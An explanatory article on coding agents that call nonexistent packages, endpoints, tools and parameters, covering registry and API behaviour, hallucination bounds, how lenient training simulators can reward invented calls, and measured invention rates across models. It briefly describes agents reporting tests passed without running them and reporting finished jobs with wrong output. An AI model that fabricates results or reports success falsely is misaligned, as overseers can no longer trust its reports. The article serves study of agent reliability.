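# Coding agents that call packages, endpoints and parameters that do not exist

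## Invented packages, endpoints and parameters, and how real services answer them

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model writes code, runs it and operates other software with little human help. The agent installs libraries, calls functions and sends requests to web addresses by name, and each name has to match something that exists. Sometimes the model uses the name of a package, method, endpoint, tool or parameter that does not exist in the system it is addressing. Researchers usually call such a name "hallucinated", but "invented" is a plainer term.

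Under that definition, a function that a library dropped two versions ago is an invented name for an agent working with the current version, and a JavaScript package is an invented name if the agent requests it from Python's package registry. In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models that were leading in early 2024 and found that about a fifth of the packages the models named did not exist.

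### How software finds packages, web services and tools

Programmers download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from a registry, a public store that supplies packages by name. Python's registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. A Python programmer types `python -m pip install SomePackage`, as pip's *User Guide* shows, and the installer, pip, looks up the name. PyPI's *Index API* documents the lookup for Beautiful Soup, a library that reads web pages. The installer sends `GET /simple/beautifulsoup4/` to pypi.org and gets back a list of files, each with a download address and a checksum, then picks a version that suits the machine.

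When asked for a package, PyPI matches only the name, ignoring capital letters and treating hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. The lookup doesn't check what the package does or who wrote it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that uploads to such registries are anonymous and get no rigorous oversight.

A Python library also has both a package name, which pip uses, and an import name, which appears in code. The two usually match, but the image library Pillow is installed as `Pillow` and imported as `PIL` because it began as a copy of an older library called PIL. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*, registries enforce no link between the two names, so anyone who sees `import foo` and installs `foo` may get an unintended or even malicious package. Cannon (2025), in *PEP 794*, proposed a metadata field in which each project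 would list its import names. Python's maintainers approved the proposal, but they decided in the *PEP 794* discussion that tools can infer nothing about a project's import names from a missing field.

The PyPI lookup is a web request. A program sends the request to an endpoint, which is an address on a web service together with a method such as GET (read something) or POST (send something). It can add parameters after a question mark, as in `GET https://example.com/orders?status=late`. The service returns a status code and usually some data. Codes in the 200s mean success. Codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and 404 means nothing exists at that address.

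A language model can only produce text, so it needs a second program, called the harness, to act for it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a cycle that starts when the harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the matching code and sends back the output, and the model then either answers the user or makes another call. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters, their types and which ones are required. The harness, or the server behind the tool, can check a call against the schema before running anything.

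Checking a call against a tool's schema may not catch invented parameters. Under the widely used JSON Schema standard, a call may contain properties that the schema does not list, unless the schema's author sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers to validate all inputs. But its sample weather tool takes a `location` and allows unlisted properties, so a call with a location and an invented `placeholder_units` would pass validation.

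### Five kinds of invented name

| Kind | Example | Usual response | What can obscure the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | `pip install _sheetfixer_` | "No matching distribution found" | Someone has registered the name, and pip installs their package |
| Version | `beautifulsoup4==999.0` | The same message, with a list of versions pip did find | Real versions that do not suit the machine produce the same message |
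| Method | `json.placeholder_load()` | An error when the line runs | The line does not run during testing |
| Endpoint or tool | `GET https://example.com/placeholder-orders`, or a tool `get_forecast` where only `forecast` exists | 404, or "Unknown tool" | The service reports success, or the harness keeps the error from the model |
| Parameter | `?myInvalidParameter=true` | Rejection with code 400, or no reaction | The service drops the parameter and handles the rest of the request |

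I put underscores around `_sheetfixer_` for safety, so that nobody can publish a package with that name. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* requires package names to start and end with a letter or number. A name invented by a model would look ordinary.

pip stops with an error when asked to install an ordinary-looking name that nobody has taken. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *No matching distribution found for X*, a help page for users of research computers, explains that pip prints this error when it finds no package with the right name, version or compatibility tags. An agent that reads the message still has to work out which of these caused the failure. Invented versions are easier to repair because pip lists the versions it did find. However, in a bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *Why pip fails to find package even though it is available*, pip rejected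 version 1.0.0 of the awswrangler library and listed dozens of others, although the person who reported the bug said the package was available on PyPI.

If someone has registered the invented name, pip installs the package and reports success. The package may be harmless and unrelated, or it may be hostile, since attackers can deliberately register names that models invent, a practice known as package squatting or slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues stress that once the name is registered, checking it against the registry's list will no longer catch the error.

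When an invented method gets caught depends on the programming language. Java and Rust check method names at compile time, so a program that calls a nonexistent method fails to compile. Python looks up a method only when it runs the line that calls it, so an invented method in rarely used code, such as the handling of a failed payment, can go unnoticed for months.

A missing endpoint normally produces a 404, but not always. In *MCP spec compliance*, the database company pgEdge admits that its server used to answer requests for unknown resources with a response marked as a success whose text described an error, and that every version it had shipped did this. A program checking the status would have missed the error, though a model reading the text might have understood it.

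Web services vary most in how they handle unknown parameters, because their designers disagree about what to do with them. HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, advises servers to ignore search parameters they do not recognise. Its example is a search for medical conditions with the single parameter `myInvalidParameter=true`. Ignoring that parameter leaves the search with no filter, and under the standard an unfiltered search should normally return every record in scope. The server must list the parameters it actually used, and a client may request strict handling, which servers should honour but need not. These measures help an agent only if its code checks the list or requests strict handling.

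Twilio, which sends text messages and makes calls for other businesses, also ignores unknown parameters. It logs warning *20001* when this happens, and the advice for that warning begins with "No harm done". That is fair if the parameter was superfluous, but wrong if it was supposed to restrict who gets a message.

OpenStack, the cloud software, has the opposite rule in its web-service guidelines on OpenDev, which say a service should return a 400 error for an unknown parameter. The guidelines give the example of the typo `?nmae=foo` for `?name=foo`. If the server ignored it, the client would get a reply that did not match its request. Guidewire's insurance software rejects unknown elements by default, but the caller can choose to have them logged or ignored instead, according to *Handling a call with unknown elements*. An agent therefore cannot infer from a successful reply that a service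 recognised every parameter, unless it knows which rule that service follows.

### Whether the error reaches the model

Even when a service returns a clear error, the model may never see it, because the error goes to the harness first. The Model Context Protocol separates "protocol errors", such as a call to an unknown tool, which the harness may show to the model, from "tool execution errors", such as bad argument values, which it should show. The rule for argument values corrects earlier wording that was ambiguous about which class they belonged to. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* argued that tasks were failing even though the model could have fixed its own call if it had seen the reason for the error.

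Implementations can be more lenient than the standard. According to Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting*, the protocol's Python toolkit returns an ordinary result marked as an error when a model calls an unknown tool or passes a bad argument. The stated reason is that the model made the call, so it should get the error message and another chance.

Home-made harnesses vary more. Developers copy teaching samples, and two in OpenAI's guide handle an unknown tool differently. One raises an "Unknown function" error inside the application. The other runs the call if the name is `get_horoscope` and otherwise does nothing, so a call to an invented tool would produce no output for the model to read.

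When models do receive the error message, they often use it to correct the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows the harness returning "Missing required 'location' parameter" with an error flag, and says that Claude, the company's model, will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Invented parameters are common enough to have their own heading in Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, which recommends strict mode, a setting that makes the model's calls follow the schema. In OpenAI's version, calls made without strict mode follow the schema only on a "best effort" basis.

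### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a script that fetches late orders from a company's web service and saves them as a spreadsheet. The harness gives the model two tools, one for reading and writing files and one for running commands.

The model starts by reading the project's files. Even at this step, it could call a tool that the harness does not offer or add a parameter that the file tool does not have. A harness that validates tool calls catches the invented tool immediately, but it catches the invented parameter only if the tool's schema forbids unlisted parameters.

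Next the model writes the script, and in one file it can invent a package, a method, an endpoint and a query parameter. The file saves without error because the file tool treats the script as text and nothing checks whether those names exist.

The agent then runs the script, and Python stops at the import with "No module named", followed by the name. Python gives the same error for real libraries that aren't installed, so the error is little evidence that the package doesn't exist. An obvious next step is to install a package with that name. If the registry has none, the agent gets its first real evidence of a mistake. If a stranger has published one, the install puts the stranger's code on the machine and the error disappears.

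On the second run, Python reaches the invented method and raises an error that names it. A wrong package often fails here too, because it lacks the functions the script calls. After the agent rewrites the method call, the script sends its request. An invented address produces a 404, which the agent can see and act on unless the script suppresses the error.

If the address is right and the model has invented only the filter, `placeholder_late_only=true`, a strict service rejects the request, but a lenient one ignores the filter and returns code 200 with all the orders, late or not. The script saves them and ends without an error, and the agent reports that the job is done. To catch the mistake, somebody has to open the spreadsheet and notice that it contains orders that arrived on time.

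In each of these cases, the agent made a call or wrote one into code, but got a name wrong. A model can also invent the result of a call. For example, it might report that all tests passed without having run them, or describe a reply that no service sent. Writers often call both failures "hallucination", but either can happen without the other. A model can fabricate the output of a tool that exists, or call a nonexistent tool and truthfully report the error. Better error messages help with invented calls but not with invented results, which don't involve a service.

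### The stages of training

Models acquire their habits in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts through tools over several steps and is rewarded for the outcome.

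Developers can use substitutes for those tools, because running thousands of practice sessions against live shops or hospital databases would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. A mock is a stand-in object or service that returns prepared answers. In a simulated tool, a second language model or substitute code generates the replies. Either kind can be as strict as the service it replaces, but it can also accept calls that the real service would reject. A model that practises against a lenient simulator can then earn its reward with a name that does not exist.

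## Why pretraining produces invented names, and how training on lenient tools could add to them

A model can learn to invent names from pretraining alone, because a good predictor of text assigns some probability to things its training text never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, on certain kinds of fact, a pretrained model that predicts well must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

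### The floor set by facts seen once

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule the way they can work out that 17 is less than 252,395. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, and so, for the most part, is the name of the package that reads files from an obscure brand of weather station.

Suppose a collection holds a million forum posts, each naming one niche job and the package that does it. In the collection, 250,000 jobs come up once and another 75,000 come up ten times each. The chance that the next post concerns a job missing from the collection is about 25%. This estimate, which uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, is the number of jobs seen exactly once divided by the number of posts.

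The same odds apply to a model that has trained on the posts and then writes another. Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model puts about 25% of its probability on pairs of job and package that it has never seen. Some of those pairs are true, but the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones. If there are 10,000 plausible false pairs for every true one, nearly all of the 25% goes to false pairs.

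The bound subtracts a few corrections from the share *s* of facts seen exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, for *n* training documents,

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

For the million posts and a perfectly calibrated model, this comes to 0.25 − 0 − 0.03 − 0.007, so at least 21.3% of the model's posts would contain a falsehood.

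The proof assumes that each document holds at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. Its most demanding assumption is regularity, which means that after training, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true, so no pattern distinguishes the true ones from the false. Errors in the data would probably make models hallucinate more. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real documents, which hold many facts each, might make models hallucinate less than the theorem implies.

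Their model also writes without a prompt and never declines to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers models that are given questions and can answer "I don't know". The proof compares writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting an answer as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The paper shows that the model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them.

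For a question that never came up in training, the judge can do no better than a coin toss. The supplement to the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), explains why: one can imagine drawing the right answer only after training has finished, so nothing the model learned can help. The judging error on such questions averages one half, and doubling it means that the model gets nearly all of them wrong when it answers. The result is

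error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. This version assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it.

The correction for sample size is much larger here than in the older bound. Only the number of posts changes in the table, while the 25% share, the 10,000 wrong answers and perfect calibration stay fixed.

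| Posts in the made-up collection | Floor from Kalai and Vempala | Floor from Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.0% | None (the formula is negative) |
| 1 million | 21.3% | 13.2% |
| 100 million | 21.9% | 23.5% |

Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it saw and guesses evenly on the rest. On the million posts, its error rate would be at most about 26%, so no theorem of this kind could prove a minimum error rate much above 25%.

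Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, which halved hallucination in some cases.

A model can therefore avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Pretraining pulls a model towards calibration, because a simple rescaling of a miscalibrated model's probabilities would lower the pretraining loss, but later training has no such effect. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program which answers from a fixed database, and otherwise says "I don't know", makes no errors and is badly calibrated. A package registry can serve as such a database, since it can list every name it holds.

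*Innovation* (2026) drops calibration from the argument. Its bound is based on how often a model produces statements absent from its training data, for whatever reason. If there are at least 10,000 unseen statements for every true fact, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the unseen statements the model produces are false. A model that names an unseen package in 5% of its answers would then be wrong in at least 4.95% of all its answers. The bound still applies after reinforcement learning, which can raise or lower the 5%.

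### How well package names fit the theory

The bounds set a floor on wrong answers of every kind, including real packages recommended for the wrong job. They set a floor on invented names only if most of the plausible wrong answers are names that nobody has registered. That seems likely when a model builds a name from words in the request, and less likely when it falls back on well-known libraries.

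Package names, unlike birthdays, also follow patterns. Developers put the name of a framework in front of the name of a task, so some unseen names are much more likely to exist than others. Kalai and Vempala account for this by multiplying the third term of their formula by a factor *r*, where any unseen statement is at most *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. If *r* is 5, the deduction grows from 3 points to 15, and the floor for the million posts falls from 21.3% to 9.3%.

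A bigger doubt is whether real packages appear only once in the training data. Developers advertise their packages, other projects list them as dependencies, and tutorials repeat the install command. Book and article titles are also repeated in many places, yet models were notorious for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the journal version, accept that their floor on the error rate is probably low for such titles. They suggest that the extra errors come from a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. I expect the same of moderately popular packages. Invented names that resemble theirs would then come from the model's unreliable memory, which a larger or better-trained model could fix.

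How well these formulas fit parameters and endpoints depends on who owns the service. The parameters of a popular library appear in thousands of code files, so the floor on the error rate is near zero. A company's internal web service may never appear, and a model that has to call it from memory is working outside its training data, where the formulas don't apply. A method that a library has since dropped is a third case, because the model is accurately repeating training data that were correct when written.

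### Why later training may not remove the guesses

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a name, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring usually discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which scores a code change by whether it passes the project's tests. Suppose an agent is 10% sure of a parameter's name. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points and the agent would do better to stop.

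This argument leaves out that coding agents can usually open the documentation. A look-up that raises the chance of success from 10% to 95% is better than a guess, even under right-or-wrong scoring. Kalai and colleagues reply that such scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing. That is true, but for a coding agent the question becomes whether training keeps look-ups worthwhile, which depends largely on the tools used in training.

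### Reward arithmetic for eight attempts

*CM2* (2026), a paper presenting a method for training tool-using agents, describes simulation by language models as the main way to provide tools during such training. A lenient simulator could leave the pretrained habit of inventing names uncorrected, reward invented calls above valid ones, or stop the model from checking documentation and dealing with errors.

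A common training method called GRPO makes the differences easy to calculate. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the formula for each attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) notes that all tokens in an attempt, the small pieces of text the model writes, get the same advantage. An invented parameter therefore becomes more or less likely along with the rest of the attempt that contains it.

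The agent in the earlier example has to save late orders in a spreadsheet. Suppose the documented way to find them is to fetch all orders and compare their dates in code. In three of eight attempts, the model instead sends the invented filter `placeholder_late_only=true`. The table shows what happens with different tools.

| Tool and task | Scores of the 3 attempts with the invented filter | Scores of the 5 documented attempts | Average advantage, invented | Average advantage, documented |
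|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tool, easy task | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Lenient tool, easy task | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict tool, harder task | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.77 | +0.46 |
| Lenient tool, harder task | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | −0.35 |

In the top row, the average score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a failed attempt gets −0.625 ÷ 0.484 = −1.29. *OR Else* (2026) warns that these values depend on which standard deviation is used. The table uses the population version. The sample version would give −1.21 for a failed attempt and +0.72 for a successful one.

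When the tool is lenient and the task is easy, every attempt scores 1. No attempt differs from the group's average, so the group contributes no correction. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples other tasks instead. The model keeps inventing the filter as often as before, unless training on other tasks changes the habit.

A simulator can avoid this without catching every invented call. Suppose it rejects only one of the three attempts that use the invented filter, and everything else succeeds. The rejected attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare failure a large penalty. The three attempts that use the filter then average −0.63, so training still discourages it.

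Training on a strict tool has limits too. If all eight attempts use the invented filter and fail, the group again gives no correction, because no attempt did better than the others. Groups with both successes and failures also become rarer as the habit fades. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups in which every attempt has the same outcome "silent". If 5% of attempts use an invented name and everything else works, 66% of groups of eight are silent, and at 1%, 92% are. Training on a strict tool should therefore reduce a common habit quickly but leave a small remainder for a long time.

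Training on a lenient tool reinforces an invented call only when that call scores higher on average than the alternatives. On the harder task, the documented route fails in two of five attempts, perhaps because the model mishandles a date format. The invented filter skips that work, and it succeeds in all three of its attempts because the lenient simulator accepts it and returns a list of late orders. The average score is now 0.75, so each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The filter therefore averages +0.58 and the documented route −0.35. A strict tool would have rejected the filter, and the same eight attempts would then have favored the documented route.

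Training also penalises the correct calls in the two failed attempts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a multi-turn version of GRPO and finds that calls which ran successfully get the same negative advantage as the later reasoning error that made the attempt fail. The overall effect is to discourage tool calls whenever failed attempts contain more tool text per turn than successful ones. An agent that consults the documentation mostly when it is struggling could therefore learn to consult it less.

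How often real simulators create this situation would have to be measured. *PhGPO* (2026) trains agents with a language model that returns a plausible response to each tool call. Such a model could easily return a list of late orders for a filter that doesn't exist. But the effect on training depends as much on how the attempt is scored as on the reply. If the simulator ignores the filter and returns all orders, and the scoring procedure checks the spreadsheet, the attempt fails just as it would with a strict tool.

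**Removing the need to check.** If a tool accepts any parameter, the model gets no practice reading errors and gains nothing by looking parameters up. The habit of looking them up may still survive when every attempt scores 1, because look-ups don't lower the score. Training discourages the habit once the score includes a penalty for extra calls.

*ASTRA* (2026) uses such a score, the harmonic mean of the share of sub-tasks the agent solves and the number of sub-tasks it solves per tool call. On a task with two sub-tasks, an agent that skips the documentation and solves both in two calls scores 1. An agent that reads the documentation first needs three calls and scores 0.8. If four of eight attempts look things up and four don't, the advantages are −1 for those that do and +1 for those that don't, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even a small gap. With a strict tool, an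 agent that skips the look-up might solve only one sub-task in its two calls and score 0.5, so the agent that looked things up would score higher.

The ASTRA experiments showed that such scoring strongly shapes behaviour. Rewarding only the number of sub-tasks solved per call sharply reduced the number of turns, while rewarding only the share of sub-tasks solved made turns multiply until training collapsed. Combining the two scores kept turns stable. The experiments didn't vary how strict the tools were.

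Other training setups give agents a reason to check before they act. In *StateAlign* (2026), an attempt ends with zero reward if the agent acts before obtaining required information. *ParaAgent* (2026) checks that the tool exists and that the call fits its schema. It also injects rate limits and network failures to expose the agent to realistic problems.

### When a strict tool fails to help

Suppose a strict tool rejects the invented filter, and in all three attempts the model reads the error, switches to the documented route and finishes the task. Every attempt scores 1 and every advantage is zero, as with the lenient tool. The model has had practice in recovering, but nothing has discouraged the first, invented call. Training with a strict tool removes invented calls only if they lower the score.

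*rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a similar problem with code tools. Each attempt scored 1 or 0 for its final answer, so training also reinforced the tool errors in successful attempts. The developers then generated twice as many attempts as they needed and selected which to train on. Tool errors within successful attempts fell significantly for both models they tested. Developers can also score each call separately. In *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026), the simulator gives −1 to a call that names a missing tool or has bad arguments, 0 to a valid but suboptimal call and 1 to a call that fully serves the user.

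Training on a strict tool can even encourage invented names if the model has no way to look anything up. Suppose that in four of eight attempts the model stops and reports the parameter as unknown, and in the other four it guesses, once correctly. The correct guess scores 1 and every other attempt scores 0. The guesses then have an average normalized advantage of +0.38, and the attempts that stopped have −0.38, although three of the four guesses were invented names. This example applies Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing to tool calls.

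### What each cause predicts

These mechanisms have different observable effects. In the table, a "base model" has had only pretraining, and a "checkpoint" is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Cause | In the base model | Over the checkpoints of reinforcement learning | With a strict simulator instead | What the invented names resemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Present, mainly for rarely mentioned software | High from the start, with no rise | Starting rate unchanged | Names in public code and text |
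| Leniency leaves the habit alone | Present | Flat | Rate falls | The base model's own inventions |
| Leniency rewards invented calls | Possibly rare | Rises | No rise, or a fall | Tools and parameters from training |
| Leniency removes checking | Model checks and recovers more often than later | Look-ups and recoveries decline, then invented names rise | Look-ups and recoveries persist | The base model's guesses about whatever tool is at hand |

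The first two rows describe the same invented names at different stages. Pretraining produces them and training with a lenient simulator fails to remove them, so a study of finished models can't show how much each stage contributes. Measuring that requires two training runs from the same base model that differ only in how the simulator treats invalid calls.

If invented calls rise over training checkpoints, lenient tools may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to call tools more, which produces more invented calls even at the same error rate, so invented calls have to be measured as a share of all calls. Guessing can also increase under a strict tool, as the last example showed. Both problems apply to the Reasoning Trap experiments, which compare invented tool calls before and after reinforcement learning.

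An invented name that matches a tool used in training is stronger evidence that the training produced it, since a model has little other reason to use that exact name where the tool isn't offered. OpenAI's gpt-oss models may be an example. When several models invent the same name, that suggests it came from the public text they share, unless their developers also trained them on the same tools.

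## Counts of invented packages in generated code

To count invented packages, researchers give a model thousands of programming tasks, collect the package names from its answers and look up each name in a registry. *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), the usual baseline, reports that about a fifth of the packages models named did not exist. The rate was about one in twenty for commercial models and more than one in five for open ones.

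### The 2024 baseline

Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. For the other half, the researchers had a language model turn each description of a heavily downloaded package into a coding task. Fourteen models each wrote 19,200 code samples in Python and 19,200 in JavaScript, and two more each wrote 19,200 in Python only, for a total of 576,000.

Code alone doesn't reveal which packages it needs, because import names and package names can differ. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import lines and took names from three other places:

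- install commands in the model's answer
- the model's reply when it was shown its own code and asked which packages the code required
- the model's reply when it was given the original task again and asked which packages would help

A name counted as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that do not exist. This rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% and 35.71%.

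These rates mostly describe what a model lists when someone asks it for packages. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python package mentions came from install commands. The instructions for both follow-up questions also required the reply to begin with a package name, unless there was no code to look at. When the code used only Python's built-in modules, the model was not allowed to answer that no other packages were needed. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for rewarding guesses over admissions of ignorance. The same criticism applies to these questions, and their wording may have caused some of the inventions.

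Many invented names recur when the prompt is repeated. The researchers picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name returned all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker needs names that recur, because the attack works only if the next user receives the same name.

Part of that recurrence may come from the test settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The main experiment generated code samples at a temperature of 0.7 but ran the package questions at 0.01, where a model almost always picks the most likely word. If the repeats used the same settings, a name could disappear because the model had first written different code, while a name that returned ten times might return less often in an ordinary chat.

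Typing errors explain few of the 76,489 distinct invented Python names, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name and nearly half were at least six characters away. Confusion between languages explains another 8.7%, which were the names of real JavaScript packages. Outdated training data explains almost none, since only 133 of the names belonged to packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

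Some models invented package names even though, when asked, they could often tell whether a name was real. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model were right more than 75% of the time when asked whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, while CodeLlama called almost every name valid.

### Five newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models, which the paper dates to between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, in late April 2026, and the stored data contain 199,840 answers. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

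For that version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. When a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. A package published after the answer still counts as invented, because it did not exist when the model named it. (About 1% of the invented names acquired a package in this way within six months.)

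The paper reports two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of all package mentions that are invented, as in the 2024 baseline. The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. The last column of the table gives the generation-level rate recalculated without refusals.

| Model | Invented mentions | Mention-level rate | Python only | JavaScript only | Generation-level rate | Without refusals |
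|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,098 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,407 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,625 | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,251 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 982 | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned packages about 30,000 times, and 1,098 of those mentions (3.63%) were of invented packages. These appeared in roughly 935 of its 39,969 answers (2.34%). The rate per answer is lower than the rate per mention because many answers mention no outside package.

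When answers list many packages, the share of answers containing an invented package is higher than the share of package mentions that are invented. Lanyado reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of 457 questions. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.76% of the same model's Python package mentions were invented, and they describe Lanyado's later rates as four to six times higher than theirs. The results may be compatible. If every answer named six packages and each had an independent 5.76% chance of being invented, about 30% of the answers would contain an invented name.

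A typical case from Churilov's data is easy to overlook. Asked to set up a monitoring toolkit, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one line that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and directly below it a line that loads `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. (The part before the slash belongs to the OpenTelemetry project, so no outsider can register the missing name.)

### Have models improved since 2024?

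Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024 and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed. However, all five newer models have lower rates than GPT-4 Turbo only in JavaScript (at most 3%, compared with 4.00%). Their Python rates are all higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, and GPT-5.4-mini's is slightly higher than GPT-3.5's.

Even that comparison is shaky, because the two studies collect package names differently. Churilov takes them from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for lists and got almost four package mentions per code sample, against fewer than one in Churilov's data. A model asked for a list probably names more obscure packages than one writing a working script, so the older method may overstate the rate in code. I would not read the figures as evidence that models have become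 better or worse.

The claim about open models is based only on DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov requested it through an alias that DeepSeek can point at any version, and some responses in the same period were labeled with a different model's name. Not all five models are their makers' strongest. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and Churilov ran it at the lowest reasoning setting to save money.

In both of Churilov's prompt sets, topics and packages popular in 2023 produced more inventions than older favourites. The rates were 5.44% of mentions against 4.79% for the prompts written by a language model, and 3.10% against 2.28% for the Stack Overflow questions. Spracklen and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024 and attributed it partly to packages that appeared after training. That can hardly be the reason in 2026, when every model had been trained well after 2023. A more likely reason is that newer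 packages have had less time to collect mentions in public text, which is what the pretraining account predicts.

### Names that all five models invent

Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, of which 104 were produced by every one of the five models (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). Those 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. The two findings are compatible, since models can often repeat a few shared names even if most invented names are rare.

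The shared names probably stem from pretraining, since four companies trained these models separately. Churilov suggests that every company's training data contains tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by its import name. Models may also extend a naming convention too far. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini share about a third of their combined invented names, while the average pair of models shares about a fifth. Churilov can't tell whether shared training data or similar naming habits explain the higher figure.

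Four of the shared names, including `@ember/service`, are modules inside Ember, a JavaScript framework. Nobody can install `@ember/service` as a separate package, but an Ember project can import it, so some of the 148 mentions of these four names could be correct import lines.

This problem is larger in Python. Churilov drops a name found only in import lines if a public conversion table links it to a real package, but the table covers only about 1,157 import names. A name also stays in the count if it appears even once in an install command. That command is an error, since pip would look for exactly that name, but correct import lines using the name may then count as inventions too.

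Any import names that the correction missed should inflate the Python rate more than the JavaScript rate, because JavaScript code usually imports a package under the name used to install it. Churilov points out that Python stayed worse than JavaScript after the correction, and this holds for every model at both levels. But the 88 shared PyPI names account for nearly half of all the invented Python mentions, and reclassifying a few dozen of them could shrink the gap considerably.

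### The superseded figures

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 shared names. The rates and the count of 127 both spread widely. A news article by 張 (2026), *幽靈依賴* ("phantom dependencies"), repeated them in October 2026, a month before the correction.

The earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which missed packages that appeared before the models answered in April 2026. They also counted import names as packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks cut the invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098:

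| Reason for removal | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| No registry would accept the name | 44 |
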